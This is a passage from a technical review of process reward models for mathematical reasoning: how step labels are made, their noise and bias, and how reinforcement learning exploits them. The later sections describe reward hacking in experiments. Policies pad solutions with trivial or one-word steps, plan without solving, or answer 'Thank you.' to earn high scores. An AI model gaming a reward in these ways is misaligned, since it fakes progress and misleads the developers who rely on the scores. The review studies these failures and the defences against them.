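The judge is most reliable on answers, which a developer can often check without a PRM, and least reliable on the reasoning that a PRM is supposed to score. PRO-Step attributes the low kappa on reasoning to the fact that deciding whether a step adds useful information is subjective. But reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, and kappa can be low when nearly all steps have the same label, even if the labellers usually agree.

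The result is somewhat better in programming. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses sampled completions instead of a model judge to label the reasoning of a model that writes software tests. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels (about 10%), but they may have been more inclined to agree with existing labels than if they had labeled the reasoning from scratch.

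A judge may also be unable to check a correct step in a specialised subject. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, labels a step as good only if it can be verified from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. This rule keeps unchecked claims from being labelled good, but it also trains the PRM to penalise correct steps that rely on obscure sources or long calculations, which advanced work in law, medicine or physics often needs.

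## Labels from sampled completions

If a problem has a known answer, a developer can use Monte Carlo estimation to label the steps of a solution without asking people or a model to judge them. *Math-Shepherd* applied this method to PRMs in 2023, and developers used it for many later PRMs, including the Qwen team's first ones.

### From completions to a label

The procedure has four stages. The settings are those of Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team.

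1. Collect problems with known answers and have a policy write several solutions to each. The team used about 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions per problem, written by Qwen mathematics models of 7 and 72 billion parameters.
2. Cut each solution into steps.
3. For each step, give a model called the *completer* the problem and the solution up to the end of that step, and sample $N$ completions. The team sampled eight, using a completer the same size as the model that wrote the solution.
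4. Count the completions that reach the right answer, $k$, and turn the count into a label. The soft label is $k/N$. The hard label is "correct" if $k$ is at least 1 and "wrong" if it is 0.

Here is the flawed solution to the egg problem, with invented counts:

| Solution up to | Completions that reach 23 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| 60 − 14 = 44 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct |
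| 44 ÷ 2 = 22 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

One completion corrected the 44 and reached the right answer, which was enough to give the bad subtraction a hard label of "correct". The first "wrong" label therefore comes one step late. The soft label falls sharply at the bad subtraction, but a correct step in an olympiad problem could also get 0.125 because the completer rarely solves such problems.

The method takes no human time but a lot of computation. At eight completions per step, labelling 3 million ten-step solutions takes 240 million completions.

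### Noise and bias

Both kinds of label can mislead even if the program checks every final answer correctly. If a step is valid but the completer succeeds from there only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that all eight completions fail and the step gets a hard label of "wrong". If a step is invalid but the completer still succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance ($1-0.95^8$) that at least one of the eight completions succeeds and the step gets a hard label of "correct".

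A soft label avoids the all-or-nothing rule but is imprecise. If a step's true chance of success is $p$, the label's standard error with $N$ completions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is 0.18 for $p=0.5$ and $N=8$. Such a step will often get a label of 0.375 or 0.625 instead of 0.5.

The table shows what happens with more completions:

| Completions per step | Chance of marking the valid step wrong | Chance of marking the invalid step correct | Standard error of a soft label at 0.5 |
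|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 34% | 0.18 |
| 16 | 19% | 56% | 0.13 |
| 32 | 3% | 81% | 0.09 |
| 128 | Under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.04 |

Sampling more completions soon gives the valid step the right label and makes the soft label precise. But it also makes the invalid step more likely to get the wrong label, because each extra completion is another chance to recover from the mistake. With enough completions, the hard rule passes every step from which the completer can reach the correct answer.

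Sampling more completions reduces the random noise in the labels but doesn't remove the bias. The bias arises because completions measure a step's value, the probability of reaching the correct answer from it, while the label is supposed to record whether the step is valid. If a valid step and an invalid step both have a value of 0.3, their counts of correct completions follow the same distribution, so no threshold can separate them, however many completions are sampled.

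Labeling errors also accumulate over a solution. Suppose a solution has eight valid steps, each with a value of 0.3. The hard rule has a 6% chance ($0.7^8$) of marking each step wrong, but a 38% chance of marking at least one wrong. The Qwen team dropped all the steps after the first "wrong" label, so one mislabeled step could turn a flawless solution into an example of an early mistake.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these errors directly. They labelled the ProcessBench solutions using four small open models as completers, with eight completions per step, and compared the first step labelled wrong with the first error marked by the human experts. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to see how often it succeeded.

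Labels placed the error too early mostly on problems the completer seldom solved, as with the valid step that had a 10% success rate. The stronger Qwen completer placed errors too late mostly on problems it usually solved, where it could recover from mistakes. Labels on these easier problems were usually roughly right, and small misses were more common than large ones. A stronger completer therefore marks fewer valid steps as wrong, but it may miss more errors because it can correct them.

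### Sampled labels compared with judges and people

Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Two contained the same 860,000 solutions, one labelled by sampling completions and the other by a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Another dataset, PRM800K, provided human labels.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
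|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | – | 66.2% |

The human labels gave the best ProcessBench score even though they covered only MATH problems and half of the test sets were harder. The comparison between the judge and sampling is the best controlled, because only the labels differ.

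The averages hide a large effect of difficulty:

| Source of labels | F1, grade school | F1, Omni-MATH | Omni-MATH errors located | Correct Omni-MATH solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 62.5 | 7.7 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Completions, Qwen's data | 74.0 | 19.8 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 60.9 | 36.1 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People, PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

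On grade-school problems, Qwen's sampled labels did better than labels from the judge or from people. A good completer solves nearly all of these problems, so if it fails eight times in a row, the solution probably contains an error. On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on the same labels rejected almost half of the correct solutions and located only one error in eight. This would be expected if it had learned from the labels that steps in hard problems tend to be wrong. A PRM that raises false alarms early in a solution loses credit on both correct and flawed solutions, because ProcessBench gives credit for finding an error only if the PRM locates the first one exactly.

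The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data failed in the opposite way, by passing nearly everything. So sampled labels don't always bias a PRM in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues take the rise from 28.9 to 40.1 as a sign that more data helps, but the two sets also differ in their problems and in the models that wrote and completed the solutions. The team's first PRMs, trained on data from 500,000 problems and at least 3 million solutions, averaged 40.2 with either hard or soft labels. This is almost the same as the 40.1 reached with 860,000 examples, which suggests that bias was by then limiting the score.

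### Why best-of-8 reversed the order

Among the PRMs trained on Qwen's data and on human labels, the ranking on best-of-8 is the exact reverse of the ranking on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 giving full credit for a right answer, even one reached through an invalid step. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer that way, and another is sound until an error in the last line. A PRM that judges steps well gives both a low score and may rank either first. A PRM that estimates the chance of a right answer scores the first solution higher, which best-of-8 rewards. Sampled labels measure that chance, so they suit best-of-8.

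The explanation is sound, but the reversal is small. The sampled labels outperformed the human labels by an average of one point across seven benchmarks. More than two-thirds of that gap comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the difference is about 13 of 272 problems.

The ranking also depends on how the step scores are combined. These results use the product of the scores. With the minimum instead, the PRM trained on human labels gets 65.6%, only 0.3 points behind. The firmer finding is that PRMs more than 16 points apart on ProcessBench score almost the same on best-of-8.

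In four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues checked, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Both the product and the minimum of the step scores depend heavily on the lowest one, so the final answer largely decided how these PRMs ranked solutions. Zhang and colleagues blame this on developers tuning their PRMs to best-of-N.

For PRMs trained on sampled labels, the labels alone could produce much of this pattern. Once a solution has stated a wrong answer, its value is zero, so even a perfect value estimator would give that step its lowest score. Roughly a third of the policy's answers on these benchmarks were wrong. Sampled labels can't explain the whole pattern, because two of the four PRMs learned from labels on complete solutions, without sampled completions.

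Zhang and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their advice to rank solutions by the last step's score when a PRM has learned from sampled labels. They tested four PRMs trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data or with its method, and the last score was the best choice for only one of them. It beat the product of the step scores by 1.1 points for a PRM based on a Qwen model but lost to it by 1.8 points for another.

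### Thresholds, agreement and the released PRMs

Zhang and colleagues tested stricter hard labels as a possible fix, counting a step as correct only if its share of successful completions exceeded a threshold, which they raised from 1/8 to 7/8 in increments of 1/8. Both best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench scores fell as the threshold rose, so they recommend the most lenient rule, which counts a step as correct if at least one completion succeeds.

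The earlier arithmetic suggests why. The lenient rule labels a step with a value of 0.3 "correct" 94% of the time. Requiring at least four successes out of eight lowers that figure to 19%. This helps if the step is invalid, but it means the rule usually rejects a sound step in a hard problem. The results suggest that rejecting sound steps did more damage in the Qwen data than accepting invalid ones.

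The team's *consensus filter* did help. It keeps a solution only if the completions and the model judge agree on where the first error is. The two sources tend to fail for different reasons, so they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same step. A completer can reach the right answer despite an error that the judge would flag, and the judge can miss a false claim that prevents the completer from doing so.

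A PRM trained on the roughly 40% of examples that passed the filter did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter therefore reduces the number of training examples needed, but labelling takes more computation because every solution needs both the completions and the judge. The filter may also discard many of the hardest examples, where the completions and the judge disagree most.

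In a larger experiment, the filter kept 1.5 million of 3 million examples. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better on both tests afterwards. Zhang and colleagues argue that noise had been hiding the difference, and that soft labels make right and wrong steps harder to tell apart by giving many correct steps a score well below 1.

The team trained its two released PRMs on filtered hard labels. The table compares them with majority voting and Qwen's outcome reward model. The best-of-64 column uses a harder mix of problems.

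| Method | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, 7B policy | Best-of-64, 7B policy | Best-of-8, 72B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 66.2% | 56.3% | 70.2% |
| Released PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 67.6% | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Released PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 69.3% | 59.2% | 70.7% |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 38.9 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 70.8% |

The ProcessBench scores are much higher than the first PRMs' 40.2. The smaller PRM also outscored the judge (61.2) that helped label its data. Both PRMs beat the one trained on human labels, but they were trained on several times as many examples, so the result doesn't show that filtered labels are better than human ones.

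Being able to find the wrong step made little difference to picking the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting in only one of the three settings, and the large PRM was no better overall than an outcome reward model of the same size.

Ding and colleagues add that much of the released PRMs' performance comes from the 72-billion-parameter judge. They regard this as distilling a large model's ability to find errors into a smaller one, so it remains unclear whether sampled labels can work without such a judge.

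### Spending fewer completions

Several replies try to make sampling cheaper. OmegaPRM, a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues, looks for the first error with a binary search instead of testing every step. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7:

1. Sample completions from step 5. Some succeed, so the error comes later.
2. Sample from step 8. All fail, so the error is at step 8 or earlier.
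3. Sample from step 6. Some succeed, so the error is at step 7 or 8.
4. Sample from step 7. All fail, so step 7 is the first error.

The binary search takes four checks instead of the seven needed to go through the steps in order. For a chain of 300 steps, it would take at most nine. Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to mark a valid step wrong by bad luck. If every valid step in this example has a value of 0.3, checking in order makes that mistake 30% of the time, and the binary search makes it 11% of the time.

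The binary search relies on success being possible before the first error and impossible after it. In a long chain of thought, the value may fall at a mistake and rise again when the policy corrects it. A search that lands after the correction would label every earlier step correct, including the mistake.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the savings on 800 wrong solutions. The first two searches in the table used 48 completions per step. Their version sampled at least 16 and at most 72 completions, stopping within that range once at least ten had succeeded.

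| Search | Steps checked | Completions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Binary search cut the tokens by 45%, and the adaptive version cut them by 64%. Sun and colleagues also start the search earlier in the solution for harder problems, because they found that first errors tend to come earlier there. Changing the starting point reduced the steps checked by only 3% relative to ordinary binary search, so nearly all of the extra saving came from adjusting the number of completions. The solutions averaged about ten steps, and the starting point should matter more in longer ones.

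*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also varies the number of completions per step. Its method starts with six, groups them by length and by how confident the model was, and then adds completions to whichever group has the most uncertain success rate, up to 32 in total. Steps with a value between 0.4 and 0.6 got 20 completions on average, while steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 got about 7. The usual fixed number in the paper's comparison is 16.

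This allocation makes the soft labels about equally precise. The standard error is 0.11 both for a value of 0.5 with 20 completions and for a value of 0.1 with 7. Hard labels would need nearly the opposite allocation, because the difficulty is telling a low value from zero. With seven completions, a valid step with a 10% success rate gets no successes 48% of the time. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by training on soft labels.

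Their PRM usually beat the other open PRMs they tested at guiding or ranking solutions. For example, with a 9-billion-parameter GLM model and beam search, it averaged 32.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 30.1% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. However, they say their training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, and MATH500 is also one of the four benchmarks, so the MATH500 results may be inflated.

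The option that takes the least compute is to sample no extra completions. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) samples 32 solutions per problem and labels every step by whether its solution's final answer is right. In the flawed egg solution, even "5 × 12 = 60" gets a "wrong" label. With ten steps per solution, the standard method would need 2,560 extra completions for the same 32 solutions.

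Such crude labels can still work because the rest of a solution after any step is one completion sampled from the policy, which makes the step's label a soft label with $N=1$. This label is very noisy, but "5 × 12 = 60" will also appear in correct solutions, and the PRM can average over the step's labels across all these solutions during training. Xu and colleagues report that the PRM performs reasonably well and suggest that more varied solutions make up for the less precise labels. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias, so the PRM still learns to estimate value.

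### Correcting for the completer's ability

Valid steps in hard problems get low scores mainly because the completer is weak, and a developer can measure that weakness. Sun and colleagues divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from the problem alone, and count the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If the completer solves a problem 12% of the time from the problem alone, a valid step with a 10% success rate has a ratio of 0.83 and passes. The bad subtraction in the egg problem led to one success in eight, so if the completer normally solves that problem 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.16 and the step fails.

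The ratio gives the right label in both cases. But a mistaken step that lowers the success rate only from 80% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75 and still passes the threshold. Sun and colleagues chose that threshold after comparing their ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that people had marked incorrect still led to right answers.

Ding and colleagues combine a similar correction with careful data selection. For their first dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems. They kept only the problems the model solved fairly often. For these problems, they accepted solutions with correct answers without further checks and sampled eight completions per step only for solutions with wrong answers.

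Because the first "wrong" label tends to come late, they also treat the two steps before it as suspect and give them soft labels. Each soft label is the success rate of completions from that step divided by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. Earlier steps get ordinary hard labels. If one in eight completions from the egg problem's bad subtraction succeeded, and the model solved the whole problem 80% of the time, the subtraction's label would change from "correct" to 0.16.

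Both groups tested their PRMs on ProcessBench:

| Labels | 1.5B PRMs, Sun and colleagues | 7B PRMs, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 26.6 | 28.9 |
| Completions, corrected | 35.5 | 56.8 to 59.1 |
| People, PRM800K | 41.1 | 56.5 |

Corrected labels did much better than *Math-Shepherd*'s in both cases. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the corrected labels slightly beat human labels without using a large judge. The lower figure comes from 101,000 examples, and the higher one from 197,000 that included labels from two more completers. Ding and colleagues report using 6% of the inference compute that ordinary Monte Carlo estimation requires. They also report a gain of 39.2 points, but the baseline is the untrained 7-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a judge.

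The higher average comes from the easier problems. The better of their two PRMs scored 80.9 on grade-school problems, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. It scored lower on OlympiadBench, 45.9 to 50.7, and the two were level on Omni-MATH. It accepted only about half of the correct solutions in each of these harder sets, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted more than 86%. Leaving out problems that the completer rarely solves makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves the PRM with few examples of sound reasoning on hard problems.

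### Ranking steps instead of scoring them

rStar-Math, a 2025 system from Microsoft, uses preference pairs in place of exact scores. A preference pair consists of a better step and a worse one, and the usual loss for training on such pairs is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

where $r$ is the model's score for a step and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the training never depends on whether a step's true value is 0.6 or 0.75.

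Eight completions per step are often enough to rank two steps, even when they give poor estimates of each step's value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, each soft label has a standard error of 0.14, but the better step gets more successes 99% of the time. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the better step gets more successes only 72% of the time, and ties and wrong orderings each occur 14% of the time. A developer can therefore avoid most of the noise by using only pairs of steps whose values are far apart.

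Sun and colleagues cite rStar-Math in reply to DeepSeek because it reached reasoning performance comparable to OpenAI's o1 using process supervision and models of at most 7 billion parameters. This supports process supervision in general, but we can't tell from the whole system's performance how much the preference pairs contributed. Preference pairs also can't remove the bias in labels from sampled completions. If the completer usually recovers from an invalid step but often fails after a valid one, the invalid step will rank higher.

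## How training exploits a learned step verifier

A PRM will score some steps wrongly whichever labels it learns from, and reinforcement learning makes the policy write more of whatever the PRM overrates. DeepSeek concluded that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). That OpenAI study measured the problem for reward models in general and did not use step scores.

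### Over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy for what the developer wants. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its performance on the real goal falls.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled the better response in each pair, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against the small reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its responses as training went on.

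The gold score rose at first and later fell. This curve fitted it well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the trained policy and the policy it started from, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Under the formula, the policy is back at its starting score at about 2.7 times that distance, and further training makes it worse than when it started.

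Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. The gold score of a policy five times as large peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, so the larger of the two policies tested didn't over-optimise sooner. That distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates, which fits the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, where the risk depends on how long training lasts.

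Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

They also worked out what random error alone would do. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point from the reward model then brings half a point of real improvement. Random error therefore shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so something else must explain the fall, such as errors that a policy can find and repeat. For step labels, this suggests that random noise is less dangerous in training than a consistent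 bias.

Best-of-N over-optimises too, but it can exploit only the verifier errors that appear among the N samples. Keeping the best of eight moves the output by a KL divergence of only 1.2 ($\ln 8 - 7/8$), and even keeping the best of 60,000 moves it by only about 10. Reinforcement learning moved it much further. The researchers caution against comparing KL distances across the two methods, but this difference is one plausible reason why DeepSeek found PRMs useful for reranking but avoided them in training.

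*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, so doing without a separate reward model does not by itself prevent overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but never derived a law for it, which leaves developers unable to calculate how much a given dataset will improve a policy.

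This evidence supports the word "inevitably" only if training continues past the peak in the gold score. The score rises before it falls, so a developer who stops at the peak keeps the gain. In mathematics, the developer can tell when the peak is near by testing the policy on problems with known answers. But the peak may arrive after a few hundred updates, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was still improving after thousands.

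### Adding up step scores rewards padding

Step scores can favor solutions with more steps, because reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards a policy receives and each extra step is another chance to earn one.

Suppose a solution has five steps that each score 0.8, and its answer is wrong. The policy appends ten trivial steps, such as "60 is an even number", which score 0.95 each but don't help solve the problem.

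| How the step scores become a reward | Five steps | With ten trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Sum, minus 0.1 per step | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.20 |

If a right answer earned another 5 points, a genuine five-step solution with the right answer would score 9.0, still below the 13.5 for the padded wrong one. Subtracting a penalty for each step helps only if the penalty exceeds 0.95, and then a genuine step that scores 0.8 also loses points.

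When a model pads a solution with ten trivial but valid steps, the PRM correctly scores them highly. A PRM that judged validity perfectly would do the same, so more accurate labels can't remove the reward for padding.

### A policy that learned to pad

This happened in a real run three months before DeepSeek published its report. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. A right answer earned 5 points, and a PRM added its score for each step. The PRM started from the same base model as the policy and learned from hard labels based on eight sampled completions per step.

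The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Checked answers | 30.6% |
| Checked answers and an ORM | 30.6% |
| Checked answers and summed PRM scores | 11.2% (after 1 epoch) |
| Checked answers and normalised PRM scores | 29.7% (after 2 epochs), 12.4% (after 5) |

Adding the PRM's scores left the model less than half as accurate as before training. Its solutions grew to many more steps, and eventually it wrote steps of just one word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96) and so on, without doing any of these things. The solution received 146 points, about as many as 29 right answers would have.

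Near the end of that solution, the PRM scored the step "nothing" at 0.13 and an emoji at 0.20. Those scores are low enough to be useful for finding errors. But when the reward is the sum of the step scores, any step that scores above zero increases it, even one the PRM rates as almost certainly bad.

The last row of the table may help to reconcile DeepSeek's two papers. It uses the normalisation from *DeepSeekMath*, which reported that step scores helped. Training with the normalised scores nearly matched training with checked answers after two epochs, but had ruined the policy by the fifth. Step scores could therefore look harmless in a short experiment and fail in a long one, although the comparison is inexact because Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO.

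The ORM neither helped nor hurt, probably because the policy was already getting the same information from the answer check.

### Clipping and differencing

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two changes to the reward, both of which put a ceiling on what a solution can collect.

*Clipping* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces anything positive with zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

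where $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. With a threshold of 0.9, a step at 0.95 earns nothing, one at 0.8 loses 0.1, and one at 0.1 loses 0.8. The five-step solution from the earlier example gets −0.5, and it still gets −0.5 after the padding.

*Differencing*, called Delta in the paper, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no PRM reward, because the answer check covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. Four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 then earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. The total is 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps after the first would not change it. Similarly, the rewards from any later step before the last onward add up to that step's own score, so a step gains nothing from the padding that follows it.

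Differencing still favours whichever next step the PRM scores highest, and that could be a bland one. Clipping evens this out by giving zero to bland and useful steps alike, as long as both clear the threshold. That may be why the combination did best:

| Reward | Accuracy, most likely token | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With clipped PRM scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
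| With differenced PRM scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

With the two changes, training no longer collapsed, and the model scored about one point higher than with checked answers alone. Gao, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that the PRM helped on every measure but one. The gains were smaller for better models. Training raised the MATH score of their strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from 83.30% to only 83.38%.

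They also tested the reward formulas on solutions they had padded by repeating a middle step, repeating the last sentence or adding nonsense at the end. Two common defences against long answers, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by the number of steps, could still score a padded solution higher than the correct one.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, but in training they add the step scores up. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch is the main cause of PRM hacking. Its method, PURE, trains the policy to raise the lowest step score rather than the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing.

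To do this without rewriting the training code, they reweight the step scores and let the algorithm add them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the lowest score. They set $T$ to 0.1, which gives the five-step solution from the earlier example a total of 0.80 and the padded one 0.85. Padding still raises the total slightly, but the total can never exceed the highest single score.

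In one experiment, researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. Each update used 512 solutions, the same number DeepSeek used. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at update 25, whether or not it also used some checked answers. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, training was still stable after 200 updates.

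At update 270, the PRM's reward kept climbing while the number of right answers dropped sharply. The same happened in every run that relied on PRM scores alone. Cheng and colleagues came to nearly the same conclusion as DeepSeek, that reward hacking is inevitable when a developer relies solely on a PRM.

### Three ways to hack a PRM

Cheng and colleagues sorted the hacking they saw into three kinds, each with a different cause.

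**Thinking without solving.** In one solution, the first three steps discussed how to approach the problem and the next six tried to solve it. The PRM gave the discussion high scores and marked down the errors in the attempt. When these scores were summed, the update made the discussion more likely and the attempt less likely, until the policy learned to plan without trying to solve the problem. Using the minimum score instead of the sum fixed this by lowering the probability of every step, especially the first wrong one.

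In one version of the algorithm, the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single very long step, so the PRM could no longer score the reasoning step by step. The cause was the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to get an advantage. This version subtracted the other solutions' average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.2, a two-step solution loses 0.4 and a ten-step solution loses 2.0, even if their lowest step scores are the same. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by spreading the baseline over tokens.

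Instead of a solution, the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and received a high score. This hacking ended the runs that used the minimum. A standard PRM scores each step from the text so far, so it cannot tell that the solution stops after "Thank you.", which contains no error as an opening line.

In the third kind of exploit, the model writes a solution with no mathematics in it, which is nearly the opposite of padding. Extra steps can raise a reward that sums the step scores, but they risk lowering one that takes the minimum, so leaving out the mathematics is safest. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a generative verifier, which can reason about the whole answer before scoring it, might catch these cases, but they left that for later work.

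### A small share of checked answers

Checking some of the answers was the remedy that worked in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues trained the policy with the PRM's scores on all 8,000 problems and also checked its answers on 800 of them. The table shows the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Answers for all problems, no PRM | PRM only | PRM, with answers for one problem in ten |
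|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(The paper gives 49.3% for the second model with the PRM only, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%.)

Combining a PRM with answer checking beat answer checking alone for all three models and needed a tenth as many answer keys. The runs with a PRM also reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% as many updates. This is some of the most direct evidence that a PRM can help in training, and it appeared a few months after DeepSeek and Kimi set theirs aside.

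The five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks because it comes almost entirely from one 40-question competition. The combination scored 82.5% there, and checked answers alone scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the improvement is spread over four of the five benchmarks. All the figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during a run. This makes PRM-only training look better than it was, because a run that later collapses can still have a good checkpoint.

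When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at update 365, even though the reward still included checked answers.

### Rewards that are never positive

To avoid padding, Zhang, Shan and colleagues use the conditional reward model described earlier, which estimates whether a solution is still on track. Each step's reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero and an extra step can't raise the total. If each of the five real steps has a 0.8 chance of staying on track and each of the ten trivial ones has a 0.95 chance, the padding lowers the total from −1.12 to −1.63.

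In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of several reward models, without checking its answers against known solutions. With an ordinary PRM, and with PQM, a version that learns to rank steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell and the outputs became almost entirely repetition. With the researchers' own reward model, accuracy kept improving, and Qwen used phrases like "let's check" more often.

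| Step reward | Average over six benchmarks, no checked answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PQM | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

These averages are calculated from the six scores that Zhang, Shan and colleagues report for each method. The conditional reward model solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 without checked answers and 10 with them. That drop is probably due to chance, so gaps of this size on small tests warrant caution.

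This is the best counterexample to "inevitably" among these experiments, because reinforcement learning used no checked answers and the policy still didn't collapse. The reward model did depend on answer keys, though, because it was trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data, whose labels are based on known answers. The formula also doesn't rule out "Thank you.", because it makes fewer deductions from a solution with fewer steps. The policy is protected only if the reward model correctly predicts that such a reply won't lead to a right answer, and a longer run or a stronger policy might produce replies that it scores wrongly.

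### The hacking that DeepSeek documented

*DeepSeek-R1* briefly documents a case of reward hacking in its supplement, with a graph. As training went on, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The reward came from the helpfulness reward model that DeepSeek used for general requests. That model gives a finished reply a single score and doesn't judge reasoning steps, so the graph isn't evidence about process reward models in particular.

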